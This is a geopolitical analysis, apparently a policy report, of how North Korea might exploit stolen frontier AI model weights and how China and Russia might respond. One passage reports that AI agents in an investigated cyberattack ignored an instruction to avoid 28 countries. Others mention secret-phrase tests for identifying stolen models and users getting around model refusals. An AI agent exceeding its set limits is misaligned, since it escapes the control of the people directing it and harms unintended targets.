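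North Korea would more naturally claim to have invented the model itself. In February 2025 a state broadcaster showed researchers at Kim Il Sung University studying ChatGPT, and one of them spoke of "ways to make it our own", according to Asia News Network's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (2025). That month a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan stressed that China had built a cheap rival to ChatGPT without advanced chips, The Korea Times (2025) reported. North Korea could claim to have done the same.

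Foreign experts would be unlikely to believe that North Korea had trained the model itself. On the earlier estimate, even 512 accelerators would need more than 15 years to train a recent frontier model, so the better the model looked, the less plausible the claim would be. A video demonstration would prove almost nothing, since North Korea could fake it with a free model or a paid account. Letting foreigners use the model would be much more convincing, but it would also let the original developer check whether the model was stolen, by testing its response to a secret phrase or comparing its answers with those of the developer's own model.

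Nuclear weapons are much easier to show off than stolen model weights without revealing everything. In November 2026 state media published photographs of Kim among what appeared to be centrifuges and warheads, but blurred some of the images and did not say where the factories were, according to Newsday's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Experts can still learn a lot from such photographs, and foreign instruments detect nuclear and missile tests, whereas a rack of servers looks the same whichever model it is running.

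If Kim wanted a national AI model for prestige, he would do better to fine-tune an open-weight model and give it a Korean name than to use a stolen one. Few viewers could tell the difference, and exposure would cause him only some embarrassment. A stolen model would look more impressive only if it did something that no free model could, and that would quickly make its developer suspicious.

### Threatening governments

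North Korea could also tell Washington privately that it would publish the weights, or use them in attacks, unless the United States eased sanctions. It isn't publicly known to have made such a demand with stolen files. The nearest precedents are its IT workers' ransom demands to companies, but a government can offer concessions that a company can't, such as sanctions relief.

The threat to publish would weaken quickly. Suppose free models catch up steadily, and the harm in each month after publication is proportional to the stolen model's remaining lead. The total harm is then proportional to the square of the lead on the day of publication, so losing half the lead before publishing would reduce the harm by three-quarters.

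| Months spent negotiating | Harm left to threaten, 4-month lead | Harm left to threaten, 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 56% | 73% |
| 2 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% |
| 7 | 0% | 0% |

Negotiations over sanctions take longer than a frontier model stays current. Donald Trump and Kim held three summits in 2018 and 2019, with more than eight months between the first and second. The talks then collapsed over how much sanctions relief to exchange for steps to curb North Korea's nuclear program, as ABC News' *North Korean leader says past diplomacy only confirmed US hostility* recounts. Easing UN sanctions also requires a Security Council vote. American officials could therefore keep talking until the model was out of date.

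North Korea could set a one-week deadline, but then it could only ask for something Washington could deliver in a week. Suspending a military exercise, as Trump did in 2018, would be more realistic than lifting sanctions. The threat would last longer if developers stopped publishing open-weight models, or if the stolen model had a dangerous ability that open-weight models took years to match.

North Korea could follow through only once on its threat to publish the weights. But as with a ransom, it could make a second demand after the first was met, so American officials would have little reason to meet even the first.

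North Korea could repeatedly threaten to use the model for hacking, because an attack doesn't use up the weights. But its hackers steal more than $1 billion in a normal year, and they would be unlikely to stop. If they did stop using the model, nobody outside the country could tell, and a government that expects the attacks either way gains nothing by paying.

A more gradual threat might work better. North Korea could use the model to find software flaws and publish them one at a time, which would show that it was serious without giving away the weights. Software makers could fix each flaw once it was public, but some users would be slow to install the fixes.

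### Why a file is harder to trade than uranium

North Korea could offer to delete the weights in front of inspectors, but the inspectors could not rule out other copies. They could instead look for machines capable of running the model, but one or two servers are easy to hide.

Unlike stolen weights, nuclear material can't be copied. When the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan in 1994, Kazakhstan no longer had it. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material, seal it and measure its enrichment. They might still miss a secret stockpile in North Korea, but every kilogram that left the country would reduce what it had for making weapons. Enriched uranium will also be as useful in ten years as it is now, while stolen weights may be out of date within a year.

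The best argument for bargaining with the weights is that Kim refuses to bargain with his nuclear weapons. Pictorial Korea says the law on nuclear forces draws a "red line" against such bargaining. Gyeong Seob Oh, a South Korean researcher writing for 38 North, says the regime still wants to negotiate with Washington to get sanctions lifted. The weights would give Kim something to offer in such talks without giving up any warheads.

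But Washington still wants North Korea to give up those warheads, and sanctions are its main way to press for that. Trading sanctions relief for an unverifiable promise about a file would be strange. Kim doesn't seem to be in a hurry to negotiate either. He ignored Trump's offer to meet in November 2026, Newsday reported, and Rachel Minyoung Lee of 38 North thinks the congress stiffened his conditions for talks. A promise not to sell or publish the weights might be a small part of a larger agreement, but it is unlikely to persuade Washington to negotiate.

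### Watching the population

North Korea already uses simpler technology to watch its people. Nolan (2025) describes a phone that takes a screenshot every five minutes. Newer phones also add watermarks that help officials trace how a file has spread, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say*. Hyuk Kim found a North Korean company advertising surveillance cameras that use neural networks. South Korean researchers found face recognition, voice analysis and visual tracking in North Korean papers. These techniques don't need much hardware, and HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* points out that they could also be used for surveillance.

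A frontier model would be far too slow to monitor everyone. The researcher Martyn Williams estimates that North Korea has up to 7 million mobile subscribers. If every phone took screenshots for three hours a day, the total would be about 250 million images a day. At the rate assumed earlier for drone video, two H100 servers could process just over a million a day, or fewer than one in 200.

The model would be much more useful against people whom the police already suspected. The same servers could process a year of one person's screenshots in about 16 minutes, or almost 90 people a day. The model could compare the images with messages and purchases and write a summary for an investigator. A good open-weight model could do nearly the same, and with either model the police would still have to collect the phones or copy their contents.

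### Running the state and writing propaganda

The state is collecting more records that a model could search. 38 North's *More Than Smartphones* (2026) says that electronic payments, now common in Pyongyang, can help the government collect taxes and monitor prices. The payments also link a buyer to a place and time. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026) says the state has also moved some medicine deliveries and ration coupons online. Ordinary databases can handle all of this, but a frontier model might help officials write the software and look for fraud.

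A stolen model would help less with poor management. Mitsuhiro Mimura, an economist writing for 38 North, thinks this worries the leadership at least as much as the shortage of equipment. Kim told the congress that local officials were neglecting new factories. A model can write a better production plan but can't make managers follow the plan, and managers who fear punishment may give the model false figures.

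Better propaganda would also make little difference at home, where the state already controls almost everything people can legally read. It would be more useful in South Korea, where North Korean agents have to pass as locals. But free models already write fluent Korean, so a stolen one would add little.

### The risk of a model trained on foreign text

Kim is worried about foreign ideas. In November 2026 he ordered local party officials to tighten ideological control over young people and ordinary citizens (Chung 2026, *Kim Jong Un demands ideological control to guard youth against ‘impure ideas’*). Oh writes that South Korean culture has made North Koreans more sympathetic to the South.

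A frontier model's training text almost certainly includes South Korean news, defectors' accounts and unflattering histories of the Kim family, and anyone with unrestricted access to the model could ask about them. The model would also tend to use South Korean expressions, because most Korean text online comes from the South. A 2023 North Korean law punishes people for using such expressions, so even an official letter drafted by the model could lead to punishment for whoever used it.

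Engineers could fine-tune the model to give approved answers. Even without such training, models don't always reject official lies. HRF describes an Estonian test of 60 models on Russian propaganda in which the highest-scoring model from the French company Mistral ranked 47th, with a score under 40%. But fine-tuning usually hides knowledge without erasing it, and users often find ways around a model's refusals. That would be a serious problem in North Korea, where a single answer about the leader's family could be a political crime.

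Kim is therefore very unlikely to let the public use a stolen model. Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor quoted by Korea JoongAng Daily, thinks North Korea probably allows ChatGPT only for training hackers and elite technical staff, and watches them while they use it. The state would probably restrict a stolen model in the same way, if only because it has so few chips. It could have trusted staff use the model to write examples for training a small filter that detects South Korean expressions, then put only the filter on people's phones. An open-weight model could also write those examples.

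## How each use would change China's reasons to intervene

China could do more than any other foreign government to stop North Korea from using a stolen model. Smugglers bring chips across the Chinese border, most of North Korea's overseas IT workers live in China, and Chinese companies carry North Korean internet traffic. Whether China would want to intervene would depend largely on how North Korea used the model.

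### A test for intervention

A government has reason to intervene when the harm it expects to avoid, plus whatever others offer it for acting, exceeds the cost of acting plus the benefit of letting things run:

Harm × share of it that acting would prevent + offers from others > cost of acting + benefit of letting things run

Threats count as offers in this section. If Washington threatens to sanction a Chinese company unless Beijing closes a server, avoiding those sanctions is part of what Beijing gains by closing it.

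Suppose a North Korean server in China would do 10 units of harm to China, and China would lose 2 units in carrying out a closure and 1 unit of benefit. Closing the server makes sense if it prevents more than 30% of the harm. But if North Korea has another copy of the model and the closure prevents only 10%, China gains 1 unit and loses 3, so somebody else would have to offer China more than 2 units to make the closure worthwhile. Because weights are easy to copy, a late intervention may prevent little harm.

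The steps open to China differ greatly in cost.

| Step | What it could stop | Cost to China | Could it stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Anything Kim can easily give up, such as attacks on Chinese companies | Almost none | Yes |
| Closing servers | Work on those machines, but not on copies elsewhere | Small | Usually |
| Arresting or expelling operators and middlemen | One team or one sale | Some anger in Pyongyang | For a while |
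| Stricter border checks | New chips and spare parts | Lost income for Chinese traders | Partly |
| Cutting internet links | Much of the remote use from inside North Korea | A serious quarrel, and no more traffic to watch | No |
| Sanctions on trade or oil | Nothing directly | A serious quarrel and possible instability next door | No |

China could tighten the border without a new law, since its customs service already refuses to clear the smuggled computers that Daily NK described. Smugglers have probably brought in more than gaming cards. The Institute for the Study of War reports that INSS, the South Korean institute that studies North Korean research papers, found Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre accelerator from 2016, among the cards in use. But even strict checks might miss one or two servers, which would fit in a few crates.

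Treating China as a single actor is a simplification, because its officials and agencies can have conflicting interests. A border official in Liaoning may profit from smuggling that diplomats in Beijing would like to end, and an intelligence agency may want to watch a server that the police want to close.

### Relations with Pyongyang in late 2026

Xi Jinping arrived in Pyongyang on 8 June 2026 for a two-day state visit, his first trip there since 2019. Xinhua's *Xi, Kim hold talks in Pyongyang, pledge to advance China-DPRK ties* (2026) reports that he called for more political trust and practical cooperation. According to the Institute for the Study of War, he and Kim agreed to expand political, military and other exchanges and did not discuss denuclearisation. The institute interprets this as tacit acceptance of North Korea's nuclear weapons.

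Trade between the two countries has recovered too. In April, it reached its highest monthly figure since November 2017, a month after passenger trains and flights resumed. A South Korean human rights group counted 3,756 North Korean vessels at the country's ports in 2025, almost twice as many as in 2023, and linked the growth to illegal exports of coal and other minerals to China and Russia. The count doesn't show how many ships carried illegal cargo, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing is enforcing sanctions strictly.

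In theory, China has plenty of leverage over North Korea. AFP's *Xi Jinping in North Korea for rare visit* (2026) calls China the North's main trading partner by far, but also notes that Kim has moved closer to Moscow. Beijing therefore has to consider that heavy pressure might push him further towards Russia. NK Insider argues that Kim wants stronger ties with both countries and isn't playing them off against each other, but Chinese officials could worry about that risk even if he made no threats. 38 North's *North Korea Briefing* (2026) leaves open how far relations with China will recover. China has just spent months repairing the relationship, so it will probably be reluctant to damage it over stolen weights that may be out of date by spring.

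### What Beijing and Washington have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials have talked about keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, but in terms that leave out North Korea. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a planned protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, a phrase that does not cover a state such as North Korea (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Five days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) mentions only development, governance and the common good.

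During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the Chinese announcement). Bessent has said that each government should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), a commentator on the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the two sides haven't settled who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

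This channel would be well suited to reporting the theft of an American company's weights, but Washington might hesitate to use it because a warning would reveal to Beijing that North Korea had something worth copying. The server's address would be the most useful detail both for Chinese police and for a Chinese intelligence agency that wanted to copy the weights.

The US-China channel for discussing AI may not last, either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but that these did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

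Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. None of this appears to commit China to act on stolen weights.

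Washington could reward China for intervening. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, which the leaders may settle when they meet in Miami in mid-December. Chips would be a less obvious reward. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip China can buy with a licence. Better chips would be more tempting, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists chip controls among the disputes the summit left open.

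Beijing might also doubt Washington's motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators argued that the United States wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more controls on Chinese AI would follow. Beijing could see a request to search Chinese data centres for an American company's stolen weights as another attempt to restrict Chinese AI.

### The uses compared

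The table applies the test to each use. The entries are inferences, since no government has faced this situation publicly.

| Use | China's reasons to act | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet theft from foreigners | Hardly change | None |
| Attacks that reach Chinese companies | Grow | Private warning, perhaps closing some servers |
| Sale to a Chinese buyer | Shrink while the sale is secret | Taking control of the deal |
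| Sale to criminals or separatists | Grow most | Warning, arrests of middlemen |
| Weapons work | Hardly change | None aimed at the model |
| Public display | Grow a little | Private request to keep quiet |
| Publication | Grow beforehand, then mostly vanish | Warning, if Beijing learns in time |

### Quiet theft from foreigners

If North Korea used the model to rob foreign cryptocurrency exchanges, almost all the harm would fall outside China, and Beijing has little reason to protect an industry it drove out. In the extreme example of Binance, the founder first set the company up in China and moved it away after the government cracked down on cryptocurrency (Condon, 2026, *Long accused of abetting crypto crimes, Binance has now become a victim*).

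Some people in China also gain from the thefts, including launderers who buy the stolen coins and traders who sell North Korea much of what it imports. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts at about $2 billion in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That is close to the country's total official trade with China in 2024, which Chinese customs valued at about $2.2 billion. If Beijing managed to end the thefts, it might have to choose between giving North Korea more aid and accepting a poorer, less stable neighbour.

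China has mostly not acted against the laundering of money stolen by North Korean hackers. In 2020 the United States charged two Chinese men with laundering more than $100 million for the hackers, and Beijing has not announced any punishment for either man. A stolen model that raised the thefts by a few per cent would give China little new reason to intervene. China might intervene if a theft were so large that Washington threatened Chinese banks, but it would be responding to the threat, which Washington could make whichever model the hackers had used.

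### Attacks that reach Chinese companies

China would have more reason to intervene if the victims were Chinese. North Korean operators would presumably try to avoid Chinese targets, but a better model could make them more likely to hit one by mistake. The model would help most in finding new flaws in widely used software, much of which Chinese companies also use. AI agents also don't always obey limits on what they may attack. In the attack on print-management software that GreyNoise investigated, the agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries.

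Harm to Chinese organisations may not be enough to make Beijing intervene. The WannaCry worm of 2017 infected computers at nearly 30,000 of them, according to the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, but Beijing never publicly joined the American and British governments in blaming North Korea. It isn't known whether Chinese officials complained privately.

The test, too, predicts a private complaint. China would give up almost nothing by complaining, and Kim could easily order his hackers to leave Chinese companies alone, so a complaint might prevent most of the harm to China. It would not help anyone else, because the hackers would keep the model and spend more of their time on targets outside China.

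### Sale to a Chinese buyer

A secret sale to a Chinese company or agency would give Beijing a reason not to intervene, because China would get part of the benefit. The size of that benefit depends on how far the stolen model is ahead of Chinese models. Under the earlier assumptions, a Chinese AI company might save $100 million on training and distillation by buying the weights.

The possible losses are larger. If the proposed tariff cuts averaged ten percentage points, they would save $3 billion a year on $30 billion of Chinese goods. If half of that reached Chinese exporters, a 7% chance of losing the deal for a year would cost China more than the company had saved. Such a loss is plausible because Washington already suspects Chinese AI companies of taking its technology. Wang notes that on 8 September three American agencies accused six of them of distilling American models, and Asia Times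 expected intellectual property to be high on the September summit's agenda. But both governments attended the talks anyway, which suggests that they can keep such accusations separate from trade.

A Chinese company that bought the weights would keep the savings while exporters bore much of the risk, so it might buy them even if the central government didn't want it to. If Beijing found out, it could cancel the sale or hand the files to a state agency. Handing them over would preserve most of the benefit and reduce the number of people who might talk. Beijing seems more likely to do that if the model has a new ability, and to cancel the sale if Chinese companies would match the model within a few months.

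### Sale to criminals or separatists

This use is the most likely to prompt action by Chinese police. Criminals with a strong model might steal from people in China, and Beijing fears attacks by groups it regards as separatists or terrorists, including Uyghur militants. China has acted abroad against crime that hurts its citizens. Since 2023, its police have brought home tens of thousands of suspects from scam centres in northern Myanmar, and China pressed armed groups there to cooperate.

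Such a sale also fits what Bessent said in May about non-state actors. Both governments could present a joint response as a success for the AI dialogue, so China would get something from Washington for a step it already wanted to take. Beijing would also have good targets, because North Korea would probably need middlemen and many of its contacts are in China.

The danger may be smaller than Beijing would fear. Most criminals and small militant groups would struggle to run the stolen model, and they can already download Chinese models that refuse few requests. But governments often react more strongly to a possible attack at home than its likelihood warrants, and an ally's sale of the weights to a hostile group would look like a betrayal to Beijing whatever the model could do.

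### Weapons work

China voted for strict UN sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017 after nuclear and missile tests, and for a time it enforced many of them. But it also retaliated against South Korean businesses after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system.

The June summit suggests that Beijing now cares less about North Korea's nuclear programme than about keeping Kim close. A stolen model would probably save North Korean engineers only weeks or months of desk work, and satellites and seismometers wouldn't detect its use. Xi is unlikely to raise the use of AI in warhead design if he didn't raise the warheads when he was in Pyongyang.

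Xi might make an exception for AI that could launch nuclear weapons without an order. China has said repeatedly that humans must control AI, and in 2024 Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A false alarm in North Korea could start a nuclear war on China's border. Beijing would have good reason to ask Kim to promise that humans will control any launch, but it already has that reason, because an automatic launch system doesn't need a frontier model.

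### Public display

If Kim boasted about the model, Beijing would lose the valuable option of claiming to know nothing about it. In September, CNN reported that an American AI system had wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and that US forces had nearly boarded it. Wang quotes a Chinese spokesperson as replying that they were not aware of the situation.

If North Korea boasted about having the model, journalists would ask where the chips came from, and American officials would ask whether the model ran in China. It would take China little effort to ask Kim privately to stop boasting, and the request would also suit Kim, who has his own reasons for secrecy.

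Beijing could benefit somewhat from the boast. Bessent said in November that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If North Korea had a stolen American model, Chinese officials could reply that American companies can't secure their own models. The theft would mostly embarrass Washington, so Beijing would have less reason to punish Kim for it.

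### Publication

Publishing the weights would give every Chinese company a free copy to study and distil, although those with foreign customers would have to worry about legal action in American courts. Criminals and militants would get a copy too.

Beijing already accepts a risk similar to the one it would face if North Korea published the stolen weights. It lets Z.ai and Moonshot publish some of the strongest open-weight models in the world, and testers found it easy to get around the refusals of Z.ai's models. If the stolen model were three to seven months ahead of these, its publication would only make China face sooner a danger that was coming soon anyway. China would have a stronger reason to intervene if the model had a new ability that Chinese developers had decided not to release.

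Timing matters more for publishing the weights than for any other use. Before publication, Beijing might prevent all the harm by speaking to Kim. Afterwards, almost nothing would prevent it, and Beijing could only punish North Korea or use the model itself. Punishment might discourage another theft, but it wouldn't get the files back.

### Copying the weights and saying nothing

If the model ran in China, Chinese authorities could probably copy the weights without North Korea knowing. They could then stay silent, which would preserve the copy's value and let them watch the hackers.

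Chinese officials might be more likely to close the server once they had copied the weights. Before they have a copy, they could lose the weights by closing it. Afterwards they would lose only the chance to watch how North Korea uses the server, so they would have less reason to keep it running. They could copy the files one week, close the server the next and ask Washington for something in return. American officials would have no way to check whether a copy remained in China.

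Beijing would also have less reason to keep the theft secret as time passed. If the model had a four-month lead, that lead would be gone after four months, and Beijing would lose little by revealing the theft. It might still keep quiet to hide how closely it monitors North Korean traffic.

Beijing might not try to get the model from North Korea, because China's own hackers might already have it and the best Chinese laboratories may be only a few months behind. Beijing would be most tempted by an unreleased model that sped up AI research, which is also the case in which Washington would most want its help.

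### If the weights came from a Chinese company

North Korea might find Chinese companies easier to steal from, since it has people who live near them and speak Chinese. It would gain little from stealing most of their models, because the companies publish the weights. The theft would matter if the model was months from release, or if its developer planned to keep the weights private.

In that case China would bear the loss and would not need an American offer to act. Police would look for the insiders who had helped and close any server they found, and Beijing would probably demand that Pyongyang stop using the model. The reaction would be strongest if the weights came from a military project or a model adapted for Chinese government work, because a copy could then reveal secrets as well as save its user money.

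Beijing would very likely do all this quietly, because a public complaint would reveal that a small ally had robbed one of China's leading companies. China would also face the same dilemma as Washington in using the incident channel. By Bessent's description, China is supposed to report a serious incident with a Chinese model, but doing so would show American spies what to look for.

### If somebody exposed servers in China

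If a security company published the address of a data centre in Shenyang where North Koreans were running a stolen American model, Chinese officials could no longer ignore the site without consequences. Washington could sanction the owner, and the new American rule on remote access to chips would give it another reason to restrict chip sales to Chinese data centres in general. Exposure would also make the site much less useful to North Korea, so closing it would upset Kim less.

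In the closest precedent, Chinese police investigated Dandong Hongxiang, a company that traded with North Korea, in 2016 after American prosecutors took evidence against it to Beijing. In January 2018 a North Korean-run hotel in Shenyang, long rumoured to house hackers, closed as China enforced a UN deadline for shutting North Korean businesses. In both cases Beijing had a named business and a legal reason to act, and its relations with Pyongyang were much worse than they are now.

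After a similar exposure today, the Chinese government would probably close that one site and deny having known about it. Chinese officials might also criticise the United States for enforcing its laws abroad. The North Korean team could move to another city with a backup copy of the weights. Exposure would therefore do more to interrupt North Korea's work than to end it, although losing even a month would be a serious loss for a team with a four-month lead.

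### How far Beijing would go

Those who expect China to act can point out that it would not have to do much. Beijing could issue a warning or close a server and present either as ordinary policing. Both are much smaller steps than the trade sanctions Washington has requested for years. Some uses of the weights would also hurt China directly. The timing also supports the case for action, because tariff cuts remain unsettled before the December summit and both governments want to show that their incident channel is useful.

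There are reasons to expect China to do nothing. If it can tolerate Kim's nuclear weapons, it can probably tolerate a language model that will be ordinary within a year. Pressure would risk driving Kim towards Moscow, and no one could verify a North Korean promise to delete the weights. Chinese officials could also easily ask for more evidence, propose a working group and wait until the model no longer mattered.

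The second case is stronger for theft from foreigners and for weapons work, where China has tolerated much worse. The first is stronger where Chinese people might be among the victims, or where the machines are in China and everybody knows it. Even then, it would be surprising, given Beijing's recent behaviour, if it cut trade or internet links over a stolen model. American officials who wanted a server closed would probably have more success giving Beijing the server's address than asking it to restrain Kim. But they would have to assume that somebody would copy the files before the server was closed.

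## How each use would change Russia's reasons to intervene

Russia could act against a stolen model in some of the same ways as China, such as closing servers or expelling IT workers. But Russia is using North Korean shells and soldiers in its war, so it has more to lose than China by angering Kim Jong Un. Its own AI is also much weaker than China's, which makes a stolen American model more tempting.

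### What the two countries give each other

Ukrainian officials say North Korea supplies about half of the munitions Russia needs at the front, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about North Korean forces joining Russia's war against Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine has an interest in emphasising the alliance, but there is independent evidence that the munitions trade is very large. Reuters and the Open Source Centre, a British research group, found that four Russian-flagged ships made 64 voyages to the North Korean port of Rajin between September 2023 and March 2025 and carried nearly 16,000 containers of ammunition to Russia.

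South Korean military intelligence estimates that North Korea has sent more than 16,000 troops to Russia since October 2024 (The Korea Times (2026), *No signs of additional deployment of NK troops to Russia detected*). Ukraine puts the total at 25,000, including replacements, with about 8,500 still in Russia (황 (2026), *우크라 정보당국 "러 배치 북한군 8500명⋯드론부대도 포함*). North Korea also sends workers. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cites Russian reports that North Korean women working in factories and kitchens and on farms earn an average of about $1,800 a month. The North Korean state takes most of such wages.

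In return, Russia supplies fuel, food and military technology. RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence* lists electronic warfare systems, modern machine tools and help with making long-range attack drones. An unnamed Ukrainian source cited by ISW says Russia has also agreed to help build a North Korean refinery that could produce 300,000 tons of fuel a year.

Moscow may already have learned how easily it can upset this arrangement. AsiaOne's *Ukraine says North Korea temporarily halted missile shipments to ally Russia* (2026) reports Ukrainian military intelligence's claim that North Korea suspended deliveries of shells and missiles in October because a Russian deputy foreign minister had said Moscow would help reduce tensions between the two Koreas. Reuters could not verify the claim or find the statement. Meduza's *Ukrainian intelligence says North Korea has stopped sending troops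 and missiles* (2026) notes that official sources mention no disagreement, and *Russia says North Korea relations remain ‘neighborly’ after reports of dispute* (Bremer, 2026) reports that the Kremlin declined to comment. If Kim did suspend deliveries over a diplomat's remark, Moscow would have to expect a stronger reaction if it arrested his hackers.

### What the 2024 treaty promises

Vladimir Putin and Kim signed a partnership treaty in Pyongyang in June 2024. It commits both countries to encourage joint research in fields including AI and information technology, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea strategic partnership treaty aims to protect int'l justice*. North Korea says it already sends AI students and researchers to Russia, and the promise to encourage research could mean little more than student exchanges. There is no public sign that Russia has given North Korea accelerators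 or a large model.

Other parts of the treaty matter more for intervention. In the English translation, *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (TRANSCEND Media Service, 2024), each country promises not to join sanctions against the other and to limit the spread of information that could be used to impose them. The second promise would give Russia a convenient reason to keep quiet about a server. Yet the treaty also commits both countries to fight money laundering, online crime and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Russia could therefore find a legal argument for either hiding the server or closing it, so the treaty is a poor guide to which it would do.

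### How far Russia trails in AI

Russia has its own language models, such as Yandex's YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat. 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese essay on Russian AI, reports that in internal tests YandexGPT 5.1 Pro matched high-end commercial models on more than 60% of tasks specific to Russian. That result is weak evidence of how well the model can hack or program.

The companies admit that they are behind. At a security conference in September 2026, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said that developing AI in Russia was very difficult under current conditions. Yandex's director of AI development agreed, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). Participants at the conference expected the gap with the United States and China to widen because Russia lacks computing power, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию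 ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026).

According to the Chinese essay, Russia's best supercomputers predate the main tightening of sanctions in 2022 and mostly use Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, which are older than the H100. Russia can't replace them with its own chips. 虎嗅网's *消失的大国* (2026), a summary of the same essay, says that Russian factories can mass-produce only chips of 90 to 180 nanometres, which were advanced about twenty years ago. CNews' *В России зафиксирован почти трехкратный рост стоимости внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports that the average cost of deploying a leading language model in Russia rose from 13.7 million roubles in 2025 to 38.8 million (about $460,000) in summer 2026.

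Yandex's largest supercomputer, Chervonenkis, had about 1,600 A100s in 2021. An A100 does arithmetic about a third as fast as an H100, so under the earlier assumptions the machine would need about 16 years to train a recent frontier model. But it could run about 100 copies of a trillion-parameter model, enough to serve about 4,000 agents, although more slowly than H100s would. Five copies would need only 80 A100s and could serve 200 agents.

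Russia could therefore host a stolen model on a useful scale, but it would have to take the chips from Russian users. It could most easily take them from Sberbank, which the state controls.

Although Russians can download the best Chinese models, their agencies might still pay something to avoid depending on China, which could stop publishing them.

### The uses compared

The entries below apply the same test as for China. They are inferences, since there is no public case of Russia facing this choice.

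| Use | Russia's reasons to intervene | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Theft from Western targets | Shrink | None, or quiet help |
| Attacks that reach Russian organisations | Grow | Private complaint, closer watch on North Koreans in Russia |
| Sale or gift to Russia | Reverse into a reason to help | Hosting the model and hiding the deal |
| Sale to groups hostile to Russia | Grow most | Arrests of middlemen, threats to withhold aid |
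| Weapons work | Hardly change | None aimed at the model |
| Public display | Depend on talks with Washington | Silence |
| Publication | Reverse, unless Russia already has a copy | Downloading the weights |

### Theft from Western targets

Russia loses nothing when North Korea steals from an American or Japanese cryptocurrency exchange, and it may gain. ISW cites a Wall Street Journal report that North Korea uses cryptocurrency to buy fuel and military equipment, both of which Russia can sell. Large thefts also occupy investigators who might otherwise be looking for Russian hackers.

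An offer from Washington could change this, and the United States has more to offer Russia than it has to offer China. Sanctions bar most Russian businesses from trading with the West, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If lifting some of them were worth $1 billion a year to Russia, even a small chance of that would be worth more than anything Moscow could earn from North Korea's thefts. But Putin would have reason to doubt that Washington could lift them, because a 2017 law lets Congress review any major easing and Trump's party lost control of Congress in November.

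### Attacks that reach Russian organisations

North Korea has spied on Russia even while seeking its friendship. Reuters reported in August 2023 that two North Korean hacking teams had broken into the networks of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker, and stayed for at least five months. Russia did not publicly punish North Korea. Kim visited Russia the month after the report, and the two countries signed their treaty less than a year later.

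This is the best evidence of how Russia would respond to an attack with a stolen model, and it suggests that Russia would tolerate a lot while it needs shells. But it is only one case, and Russian officials may have complained privately or held back technology in response.

A frontier model would make such spying more dangerous for Russia, because the model would help most against well-defended networks like those of missile makers. North Korea also has the most reason to steal what Moscow refuses to share. If Russian investigators found that a model running in Russia had helped steal from a Russian missile maker, they would almost certainly shut down the server. If the model were running in Pyongyang, Russia could only complain or slow its own deliveries.

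### A sale or gift to Russia

If North Korea offered Russia the weights, Moscow would have a reason to protect the theft. On the earlier assumptions, a Russian agency should pay at most $18 million for a model with a four-month lead. Five thousand North Korean workers earning $1,800 a month each would bring in the same amount in two months, so Kim might prefer to trade the weights for something harder to buy.

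Computing power would be the obvious thing for Russia to contribute. If Russia provided 80 accelerators and North Korea provided the weights, they could run and share 200 agents, compared with about 40 on the two servers North Korea could probably get at home. Russia would end up with its own copy of the model, and neither country would need to pay the other. The Russians would probably keep the model off the internet, in case its American developer had hidden something in it.

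A Russian company would also have less to fear from exposure than a Chinese one. Sberbank is already under American sanctions and has few Western customers to lose. It could use the stolen model to write training text for GigaChat, and outsiders would struggle to prove that it had.

The main risk for Moscow would be damage to its talks with Washington. On the earlier assumptions, a four-month lead was worth about $20 million. If exposure of the deal could cost Russia $1 billion in sanctions relief, a 2% chance of exposure would cancel that benefit. The deal would therefore be most attractive to Moscow when it expected no sanctions relief anyway.

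### Sale to groups hostile to Russia

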